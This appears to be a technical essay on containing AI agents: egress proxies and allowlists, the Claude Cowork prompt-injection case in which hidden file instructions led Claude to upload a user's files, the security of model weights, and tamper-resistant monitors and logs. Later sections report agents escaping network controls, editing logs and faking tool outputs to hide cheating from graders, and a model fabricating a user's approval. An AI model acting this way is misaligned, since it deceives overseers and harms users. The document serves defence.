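METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a detailed version of this design in Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations. By default, a sandbox can reach only the cluster's own name lookup service and the other containers in the same test. At the strict setting, the person who launches the tests names the permitted hosts. If they name none, Hawk will not run a task configured to use the internet.

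The proxy has to be the only route out of the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked OpenClaw to find out where it was running. They added a proxy to hide the institute's internal addresses, but the agent went around it and connected directly to outside services. Although that proxy wasn't meant to confine the agent, the same gap would let an agent bypass an allowlist. When there is no other route, programs that ignore their proxy settings fail to connect, as happens with ssh and some Java programs in Hawk.

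An approved domain name also shouldn't lead back to the builder's own servers. SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents introduced in *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), rejects a permitted name if it points to an internal address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which presents a design for agents on Kubernetes, notes that builders can't list IP addresses instead of names, because outside services change their addresses.

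Hawk's proxy logs the host, path and result of each request it forwards, along with the rule that allowed it. METR warns that this log can lose records, although the blocking doesn't depend on the log. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, GitHub puts a warning in the pull request, where somebody is likely to read it. The warning shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. If an agent asked to fix a test tried to contact an unknown server, the reviewer should probably find out why before merging.

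The builder also has to decide what happens when an agent requests an unlisted destination. NemoClaw holds the request and asks an operator to approve or deny it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. This is convenient while somebody is setting up an agent and learning what it needs, but asking a person is weaker against phishing than blocking the request automatically. Claude Code also asks the user by default, but Anthropic lets a company's administrators block unlisted domains instead.

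### Should the proxy decrypt the traffic?

A proxy that adds credentials usually has to decrypt requests, but one that only checks destinations can forward them unopened.

Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It allows or blocks connections based on the host name the program supplies, so it can allow github.com but can't distinguish downloading a repository from uploading a file. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain this broad can let data out, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination and reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. Builders who need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

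A decrypting proxy can apply rules to a request's path and its method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. NVIDIA's OpenShell can enforce read-only access to GitHub this way. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar option that limits the cloud version of Codex to methods that normally only read.

Rules that filter requests by HTTP method need exceptions, because git uses POST even to download a repository. Hawk therefore allows the specific requests git sends to download code from GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, but still blocks pushes.

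METR points out that even under a strict read-only rule, a request's path, query and headers can all carry data out, and a service may do more than return a page in response to a GET. The rule still blocks ordinary uploads and most changes to outside systems.

Decrypting traffic is harder than adding a few rules to a settings file. Every sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some software won't work. Hawk's proxy doesn't support WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC, which are common ways for programs to communicate. Programs that accept only a service's original certificate and browsers that keep their own list of trusted certificates also fail. The proxy can read any passwords and private data in the requests, which makes it a more attractive target.

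Checking an agent's web requests can add only a modest delay. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a filter for browser-using agents that checks each request and adds 7–15% to latency. Uchibeke's company makes a different kind of agent control, so he has no obvious reason to make this one look good.

| | Proxy that reads only the host name | Proxy that decrypts requests |
|---|---|---|
| Can enforce | Which hosts the agent may contact | Hosts, paths and methods, and in some designs the account |
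| Can record | Host and amount of data | Host, path, method and result |
| Main weakness | Can't see what the agent does at an allowed host | Data can still leave in requests that the rules allow |
| Cost | Little setup and few compatibility problems | Certificates in every sandbox, some broken programs, some delay |

The extra work is most worthwhile for hosts where anyone can open an account and upload files. Claude Cowork's allowlist included such a host.

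### How files left Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through a domain on Cowork's allowlist.

The domain was Anthropic's own API, which programs use to reach Claude. It had to be on the list because Cowork can't work without it. But the API also stores files, and it accepted uploads to any customer's account. Claude followed hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the list.

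The virtual machine held and the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. Anthropic's claim that the sandbox worked perfectly is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A better model didn't solve the problem either. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but the manipulation also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

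Anthropic already knew about the weakness, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai before Cowork existed. Anthropic first dismissed his report as a model safety issue, outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, and then accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. A narrower network rule would have stopped the upload whatever the model did. The first classification directed attention to the model instead, though it was understandable, since the model did follow instructions it should have ignored.

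Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat its allowlist as a set of destinations that Claude could safely contact. It now thinks of each entry as granting capabilities, because the agent can use every function it can reach at that domain. By this standard, a builder who trusts the company that runs a site still has to know whether the site accepts uploads, whose accounts can receive them, and whether the site will contact other sites on request.

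Anthropic kept its API on the allowlist but fixed the problem by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests carrying the token issued to the virtual machine for the user's Cowork session, so it rejects requests made with anyone else's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, while the virtual machine can identify where the request came from. However, code with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, and in July 2026 two security companies reported ways to gain such control.

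A builder who hosts the sandboxes can avoid this by running a separate proxy outside each one, as Hawk does at its strict setting. Because each proxy serves only one sandbox, it can also add the right credential to each request, but it still has to remove any others. METR warns that its proxy replaces a key in the usual header, but that a key elsewhere in the request still reaches the service. Hawk's rules therefore limit which paths the agent can use, but not which account.

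### The services an agent needs

Few builders can solve this by leaving every risky service off the list. The agent in the repository task needs packages, may need to search for an error message, and can't do anything without a model.

OpenAI offers Codex users a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading dependencies. The list includes github.com, gitlab.com and docker.io, which also host user uploads. METR says its network rules don't stop an agent from sending data to an allowed host, such as by uploading it to a package index. Package services can also have software flaws. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got past the network controls through a package mirror they were allowed to use.

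Package services can also give the agent things it shouldn't have. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, used programming tasks from real repositories. The public download service for the Go language supplies any later version of the same repository, so an agent could download the finished fix instead of writing it.

Builders can reduce the agent's need to download packages by installing them before it starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase in the cloud version of Codex that installs dependencies with network access, after which the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This suits the repository task, because fixing a test seldom requires a new package.

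But setup also runs third-party code. In Codex, setup scripts have full internet access, and GitHub's firewall for Copilot doesn't cover setup steps. A malicious package could send the source code away while it installs, before the agent starts. The egress proxy in *Avalon-M1* can apply one set of rules during setup and switch to the agent's rules before the agent runs its first command, so a builder can restrict both phases.

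A search query sends text chosen by the agent to an outside company. Houlamy and colleagues point out that when the model provider runs the search on its own servers, the traffic never passes through the builder's proxy. Search results can also contain prompt injections. Claude Code gives the model summaries instead of the raw results, which Anthropic says reduces this risk.

If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox needs a connection to the model service, which may also offer file storage, hosted search and code execution. SplitBench blocks these other functions with a relay, a small program outside the sandbox that forwards only requests for model output. Houlamy and colleagues worry about storage even in the builder's own account, because one run of an agent could leave files there for another. A rule like Cowork's, which checks only whose token a request carries, wouldn't prevent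 that.

Running the harness outside the sandbox removes this opening. In Hawk, the harness makes all the model calls, so the sandbox has no key or address for the model service. The model provider still receives whatever the agent reads, as it does with self-hosted sandboxes.

### Tools, host and network

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released a set of sandboxing tools and a protocol for choosing among them. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

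- tooling, which restricts the tools a model can use and whether it can run code
- host, which keeps the model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the machine underneath
- network, which controls how the model interacts with outside systems, including the internet

A sandbox that protects the host well may not restrict the network at all. Hawk has separate settings for the two, so a researcher can run an agent in a virtual machine and give it full internet access. This setup protects the host better than an ordinary container with no internet access, but a stolen file can leave it much more easily.

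Cowork's files leaked through a virtual machine even though nobody had broken out of it. If a vendor says only that its agent runs in a virtual machine, a reviewer learns about host isolation but nothing about network restrictions. Docker's *Isolation layers* also lists the hypervisor and the network separately for its agent sandboxes.

The axes can still undermine one another. Anthropic warns that an agent that can alter system files might use them to gain network access. A tool that runs outside the sandbox can also bypass network restrictions. For example, custom tools in Inspect can keep their internet access when the container has none. GitHub's firewall has a similar gap because it covers commands that Copilot runs in its shell but not MCP servers.

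### What network control protects

Network control limits where stolen data can be sent. It applies equally to source code, credentials and any model weights in the sandbox, whether the theft is caused by a prompt injection, a deceived user or the model itself. Because weights are very large, limiting upload volume can further protect them. If the agent finds a credential, it can still use it on any permitted service that accepts it. Anthropic cautions that any approach that allows some outbound traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

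Network control also limits which outside systems the agent can harm. An agent that can reach only a package registry can't attack a stranger's website, but it could still attack the registry. Network control also doesn't block a harmful request that looks normal. Uchibeke notes that sandboxes don't enforce rules such as spending limits or lists of approved recipients, so a payment to the wrong person can pass through a permitted payment service.

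Restricting the network does not prevent damage inside the sandbox. The agent can still delete the repository, use up the machine's memory, or add a backdoor that leaves in an approved push. If the session log is in the sandbox, the agent may be able to change it. The proxy's record is safer because it is outside the sandbox, but it covers only network requests.

### What the agent loses

Accomplish AI, which reported the escape from Cowork's virtual machine on Macs, has measured how restrictions of this kind affect agents' success rates and costs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only 205 domains, couldn't write to system files and had no administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by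 16% to 167%.

The network rules were probably not the main cause of the lost successes. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the policy, agents succeeded 72.5% of the time without restrictions. Taking away administrator rights alone reduced this to 66.9%. Adding the allowlist, the read-only system files and the remaining limits reduced it only to 65.1%. The network rules therefore accounted for at most part of the last 1.8 points, unless the restrictions interact.

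The allowlist was generous, though. The official solutions to 36 tasks needed the network, and 21 of the 30 domains they used weren't on the list. Yet the network rules alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent files from permitted sites. An agent with no internet access, or with an allowlist of three domains, might do much worse.

Agents ran into the network restriction more often than any other. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 included at least one blocked connection, and those runs averaged about ten refusals each. Agents seldom gave up. On two tasks that the researchers studied closely, agents usually built the missing tools from source code or found substitute data, and the median cost roughly tripled. The success rate held at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Because agents are this persistent, a long list of refusals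 isn't good evidence of an attack, and the addresses they tried are more informative.

Some of the wasted effort may be avoidable. The agents in this study received no explanation of the policy and found each limit only when something failed. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* returns an immediate refusal with the reason, so a program doesn't wait for a connection that will never open. In NemoClaw, the agent receives a description of the rules before each turn. None of these sources measures how much effort either method saves, but both are easy to try.

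Builders can also find out what an agent needs before they block anything. *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that lets traffic through but records what a policy would have refused. For the repository task, a builder could run a few ordinary fixes in this mode, using a public repository and no real credentials, and then decide whether to allow each recorded domain, since some of the requests will be for things the task didn't need.

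## Keeping model weights out of reach

For most builders, the network rules around a sandbox don't protect the model's weights, because the weights aren't in the sandbox. Whether an agent could steal them depends mainly on which machine holds them, so moving the harness into or out of the sandbox usually makes little difference.

### Three places the weights can be

In the repository task, a customer's agent calls a hosted model. The weights are in the provider's data centre, and the provider's security separates them from the agent's commands. The public interface accepts and returns text, wherever the customer runs the harness. As with the agent on Shlegeris's laptop, removing every boundary on the customer's side would not give the agent any more access to the weights.

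When a research agent inside an AI company queries an internal inference server, the boundary is that server's interface and the network rules around it. Redwood Research recommends restricting which connections can leave the agent's machine and which can reach the inference server. It also sees no reason to let inference servers open outgoing connections. They can still answer requests over connections that other machines open.

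The interface also lets the company monitor how the model is used. Redwood Research compares the agent to an employee. If employees use an internal interface, the company can check every request, but if they have the weights, they can by default do whatever they want with them. Monitoring also helps against an agent that uses the inference server to run an unauthorised copy of itself, which it can do without stealing the weights.

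In the third case, the research agent's machine holds weights that its commands can read, so only egress controls keep a copy from leaving. Some research, such as studying a model's internal workings, needs this access. A reviewer should ask which model's weights are on the machine, because an agent that trains small test models may hold nothing worth stealing.

| Agent | Where the weights are | What separates the agent's commands from them | Effect of moving the harness |
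|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent using a hosted model | The provider's data centre | The provider's perimeter and public interface | None |
| Research agent using an internal inference server | The company's inference server | The internal interface and network rules | Small, if the harness receives only text |
| Research agent with weights on its machine | The agent's own machine | Nothing | Small, because the commands can read the weights either way |

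### Giving researchers an interface instead of the files

An AI company can often turn the third case into the second. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that even authorised researchers not be able to read the weights directly, and describes three alternatives.

The company can offer a few functions that its security team has reviewed. To support fine-tuning, for example, one function could run the model on a researcher's inputs, and another could do the calculations needed to adjust it. The team has to consider repeated use, because a function that reveals very little about the weights each time may reveal all of them if someone calls it often enough.

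The company can instead let researchers run any code they like next to the weights but strictly limit how much output can leave. The most flexible option is an isolated network, where researchers have full access but can't connect to anything outside or carry storage devices in or out. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, meet none of these conditions because they provide full access to the weights.

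The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It describes a company network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within the network contain the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave. AI models' experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without those weights.

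This would make some research awkward. For example, interpretability work on a sensitive model has to happen inside the enclave, where an agent couldn't freely write and run new code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a capable model in the enclave could send out high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. They count misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specifically for them yet. They expect defences against foreign governments to provide much of the protection needed.

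The weights also need protection on the inference server. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code. In principle, an attacker who controlled the rest of the server still couldn't read them. In 2024, RAND considered this technology not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still see gaps. For example, the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks.

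An agent that writes a company's infrastructure code could weaken any of these defences, so people should review its changes before deployment. RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code. For stronger security, it also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours, so that others have time to notice and block a malicious change.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

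A password fits in a single message, but the weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the simplest argument for upload limits: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

The time needed to copy the weights over the network is their size divided by the permitted rate. RAND gives the example of a 1 TB model and a researcher who may take 1 GB of output a month from the machine that holds it. At that rate, copying the whole model would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

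RAND also suggests limiting the number of accounts that get such a quota, for example to 50. If an attacker controlled all 50, the time would fall from 1,000 months to 20. The attacker may not need the whole file, because models often work well with their weights stored less precisely, and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

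| Permitted output | Time to copy 1 TB | Time if 100 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's quota (1 GB a month) | 83 years | 8 years |
| Fifty quotas (50 GB a month) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (50 GB a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for stronger security, a hardware-enforced limit on all network connections combined. The table shows why the total matters more than the quota per person. RAND elsewhere suggests keeping the total below 1% of the weights a year, or 10 GB for this model. Fifty full quotas would come to 600 GB a year, so a company can't adopt both RAND's quota and its 1% limit unchanged.

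A limit that only slows theft is still useful, because the company has more time to notice and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, independently of other days. Its chance of catching a theft that takes 200 days would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

### Can a public service have an upload limit?

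Researchers can work within a small quota on outgoing data, but a company that serves millions of customers has to send out a lot of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a 1 TB model whose servers send out about 1,000 GB a day. An attacker who could use all that traffic could copy out the weights in about a day.

They propose checking the replies as well as counting them. A separate, trusted server repeats a sample of the model's calculations to test whether the model would have produced those replies. An attacker would have to change replies to hide data in them, and the check limits how much they could change without being noticed. In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the best result left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. At that rate, an attacker could take at most 5 GB a day,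 so stealing the 1 TB model would take at least 200 days.

This defence assumes that an attacker has tampered with the inference server. It doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same reply. It therefore helps more against hackers than against a misaligned model.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* examines whether a company could keep the total data it sends out over a model's lifetime smaller than the model's weights. Its example is a hypothetical future model of 100 TB that writes a short book for every person on Earth, which is about 8 × 10^14 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text).

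The company could compress this text heavily by keeping copies of a weaker model inside and outside the secure data centre. The strong model's servers would then need to send only the information that the weaker model couldn't predict. At 0.1 bits per token, all the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment with older models, the compression reached just under 1 bit per token, and the author thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. A smaller model's weights would take up less space than the books, and the author notes that more efficient training could shrink future models considerably.

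The author gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the data centre physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. These odds seem sensible for an idea that depends on figures only AI companies have, such as how much text each model produces.

Companies can also send less data out of the data centre. They can keep rejected drafts there, along with any of an agent's intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter design, in which the most capable models would only answer a weaker model's questions, within a fixed number of bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply to the user.

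### Objections to upload limits

Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered limiting output an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm such work. Both could be right about different systems, since the same monthly limit might be generous for a researcher who only needs test scores and unworkable for a public service that produces video.

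The calculation also assumes that the company knows how much data a thief needs. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, based on tests mostly on small models, that a thief can compress the weights far more than companies usually assume, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. A company should therefore set its limit well below what the file size suggests and recalculate it as compression improves.

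The limit also has to cover every route by which the weights could leave. A cap on one server achieves little if another server holds a second copy without a cap, or if somebody can carry a disk out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still holds if the software around it fails. They also say the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs to send. Otherwise, the company needs other controls.

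Strict caps can interfere with training as well. The draft standard requires each enclave to be in a single building and any transfer over the limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements may rule out training one model across several sites.

Upload limits don't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Redwood Research thinks this is probably considerably less bad than theft but could still cause huge problems. Redwood guesses that a company could make it hard for an intruder to keep this up without eventually being detected. The limits also don't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of the techniques used to build a model.

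### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report also sorts security into five levels, which companies and researchers still use. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access limited to relevant staff |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for staff |
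| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct read access, approval by two people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the lower two levels. At the top, some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

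RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips. Its acknowledgments include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but this doesn't mean that they endorse it or that their companies have adopted it.

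RAND has become more optimistic about a narrower goal. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs trained models and could be built by companies now with proven technology. Some of its links can physically carry data in only one direction. The facility's software is fixed and its connections are limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It wouldn't suit a research agent that needs to install new packages every day.

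### What AI companies say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on traffic leaving the secure environments that hold its model weights, together with a set of stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that copying a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

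Anthropic gave no figures for the permitted rate, so outsiders can't repeat the division for its models. Anthropic did find that introducing limits, even before they were strict, forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. Other companies therefore have a practical reason to start measuring outgoing traffic before they know what limit to set.

Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some code changes and uses Claude to help review routine ones. Using Claude saves time on minor updates but is a weaker check on model misbehaviour if Claude also wrote the code.

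Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different threats. SL3 is meant to stop insiders. ASL-3 excludes state hackers who specifically target the company and "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It lists only people and organisations as attackers, not models. If a research agent with weights on its machine counted as an insider, it would be excluded too. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from "ASL-3" that a company has protected its weights from its own agents.

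OpenAI has published less detail about its limits. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported investing significantly in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including for unreleased weights. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a later document in which OpenAI advises encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and running models in sandboxes with restricted egress.

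After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI locked down its research systems further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It doesn't mention weights by name, but an internal inference server needs this kind of separation.

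On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on outside security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same reviews as placing them below SL3. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may not reliably stop criminal groups and insiders. On either account, neither company could count on stopping a capable government.

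### When the weights are already public

Some builders run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. The builder doesn't need to protect the weights from theft unless they have trained the model further on private data and want to keep the new version to themselves.

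An agent built on an open model still carries the other risks, such as leaking a repository token, deleting a customer's files or using up a shared cluster. The builder also takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do, such as watching for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) draws attention to both weaknesses named in its title.

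Running the model locally also creates a risk of tampering. If the agent's commands can write to the weights or the model server's settings, they could change how the model behaves in later sessions. The builder can prevent this by keeping the model server outside the sandbox, as OpenShell allows. An AI company needs the same arrangement to keep the model on its internal inference server from being copied.

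## Keeping monitors, logs and approvals out of reach

Slowing a theft of model weights gives a company more time to notice it, but only if the agent can't disable the monitoring. Builders who hold no weights have the same problem, because they also rely on logs and approval steps to find out what an agent has done. Where a monitor runs determines what it can observe and whether the agent's code can alter it.

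### Five places for a monitor

Suppose that in the repository task, a malicious package reads a configuration file while the tests run and tries to send it to an unknown server.

A monitor inside the sandbox could record the package opening the file, which is more detail than any other position offers. But it runs alongside the code it monitors, and if that code gains administrator rights in the sandbox, it can stop the monitor or change its records.

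A monitor in the harness receives the user's request, each tool call before it runs, and the output afterwards. It can compare an action with the request and block it. In this example, though, the monitor receives only an ordinary command to run the tests and whatever the tests print.

A monitor at the model's interface, either on the inference server or at a proxy in front of it, receives the model's prompts and replies. It would also miss the package, because the package acts without calling the model. Such a monitor is more useful when the model itself decides to do something harmful, especially if it can read the model's reasoning.

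After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring, aiming to cover every workload where a model has tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. That claim is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI built the system after learning what to look for.

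A network proxy would record the attempt to reach the unknown server, and an allowlist would block it. But the proxy would not record the package reading the file or anything else that happens only inside the sandbox.

A monitor on the host can observe more inside a container than inside a virtual machine. Containers share the host's kernel, so the host can observe their processes, whereas a virtual machine looks like one large process from outside.

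| Position | What it can observe | What it misses | Can the agent's code alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Files, processes and commands | Tools that run elsewhere; usually the conversation | Yes, if the code gains enough privileges |
| Harness | The request, tool calls and their results | What a program does while it runs | Yes, if the harness shares a machine with the commands and nothing separates them |
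| Model's interface | Prompts, replies and sometimes reasoning | Anything done without the model | Not directly, but a compromised harness can send it a false history |
| Network proxy | Destinations, and the requests themselves if it decrypts them | Local damage; the purpose of a permitted request | Not if it runs outside the sandbox |
| Host | Processes in a container; total resource use of a virtual machine | Most activity inside a virtual machine | Only by escaping the sandbox |

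A builder who can maintain only two of these should probably choose the harness and the proxy. Both can block actions as well as record them, and neither has to run on the same machine as the agent's commands. Control protocols are procedures for using a possibly hostile model safely, and the guarantees in analyses of them depend on the agent being unable to alter the monitor.

### When the harness and the commands share a machine

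If the harness and the agent's commands share a machine and a user account, a malicious package could switch off a permission check, do something harmful and then delete the record of it.

Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. Operating systems protect their own logs better by restricting who can write to them or marking a file so that programs can add lines but not change old ones. Agents on a shared machine could use the same protections, although code that gains administrator rights could remove them.

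Storing the log on another machine is safer. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps an append-only session log this way, outside both the harness and the sandbox. Code in the sandbox can't write to the log directly. The harness can add events, so an attacker who takes it over partway through a task can record false ones. But the attacker can't use the log's append-only interface to rewrite earlier events, which may include the start of the attack.

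A separate log also preserves what is no longer in the model's context. Harnesses often summarise or remove old tool results to save space, so an investigator who has only the final conversation could miss an early step.

### What a log can prove

Many designs make a log tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash:

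h(n) = H(h(n−1), n, entry n)

If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches. They could calculate a new one, but then entry 41 wouldn't match, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the operator needs to regularly copy the latest one to a place the attacker can't change. If the operator does this once an hour, the attacker can still rewrite any entries added since the last copy without breaking the chain.

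A log can be missing events even if its chain is intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, protects the events it records but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a log's completeness against a second record that the agent doesn't write. For the repository task, the code host's list of pushes could be that record. A push that appears there but not in the session log would mean that something had bypassed the harness or that the log had lost an event.

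Logs can also leave out important details. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that a draft internet standard requires a log to include the action an agent requested, but not parameters such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show that an agent sent a payment without showing who received it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording parameters and results as well as the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Such a log will contain a lot of private data, so the builder has to restrict who can read it.

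### Models that tried to change their records

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that some models tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't discover that they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models were trying to mislead human reviewers.

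METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same month, qualifies this result. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Agents edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. METR found no case where an agent changed a past entry in a real transcript.

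However, at least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, contained false tool outputs. The agents had gained control of part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcripts recorded results that the commands hadn't produced. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding if OpenAI means that no agent altered the records after the system wrote them. An append-only log can preserve a false result, which is another reason to compare the log with a second record.

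The false outputs METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR can't rule out subtler ones, partly because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, before agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems.

The evidence supports keeping the real log away from the agent's commands, but a later model might be better at tampering. We can't infer much from this result about designs that keep the only log inside the sandbox. These models were trying to fool an automated grader, so the result doesn't show how well the records would survive a model determined to deceive human investigators.

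The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and made little effort to hide them. METR isn't sure why. Reading the reasoning is useful while agents remain this open, but a builder shouldn't assume they will.

### Deciding permissions on another machine

A builder can move the permission check out of the agent's reach along with the log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and allows or blocks each tool call. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it can't read or change the permission rules.

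The user signs each message with a secret key. The gateway checks the signature and rejects messages that have already been used or whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message in the session. The gateway looks up what that user may do, checks details such as file paths and payment recipients, applies rate limits, and then allows or denies the call.

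It records each decision in a hash chain. To delete personal data, it erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be checked.

With this design, an attacker gains nothing by writing "the owner has approved this" in a document the agent reads, because the gateway ignores such text. The gateway checks who sent the latest message and what that person may do, but not whether they agreed to this particular action. In the case where Claude Fable 5.1 fabricated a user's approval for deleting a job, the gateway would presumably have allowed the deletion if that user had the right to delete jobs. To get approval for a specific action, a builder needs the user to confirm it through a channel the agent doesn't control.

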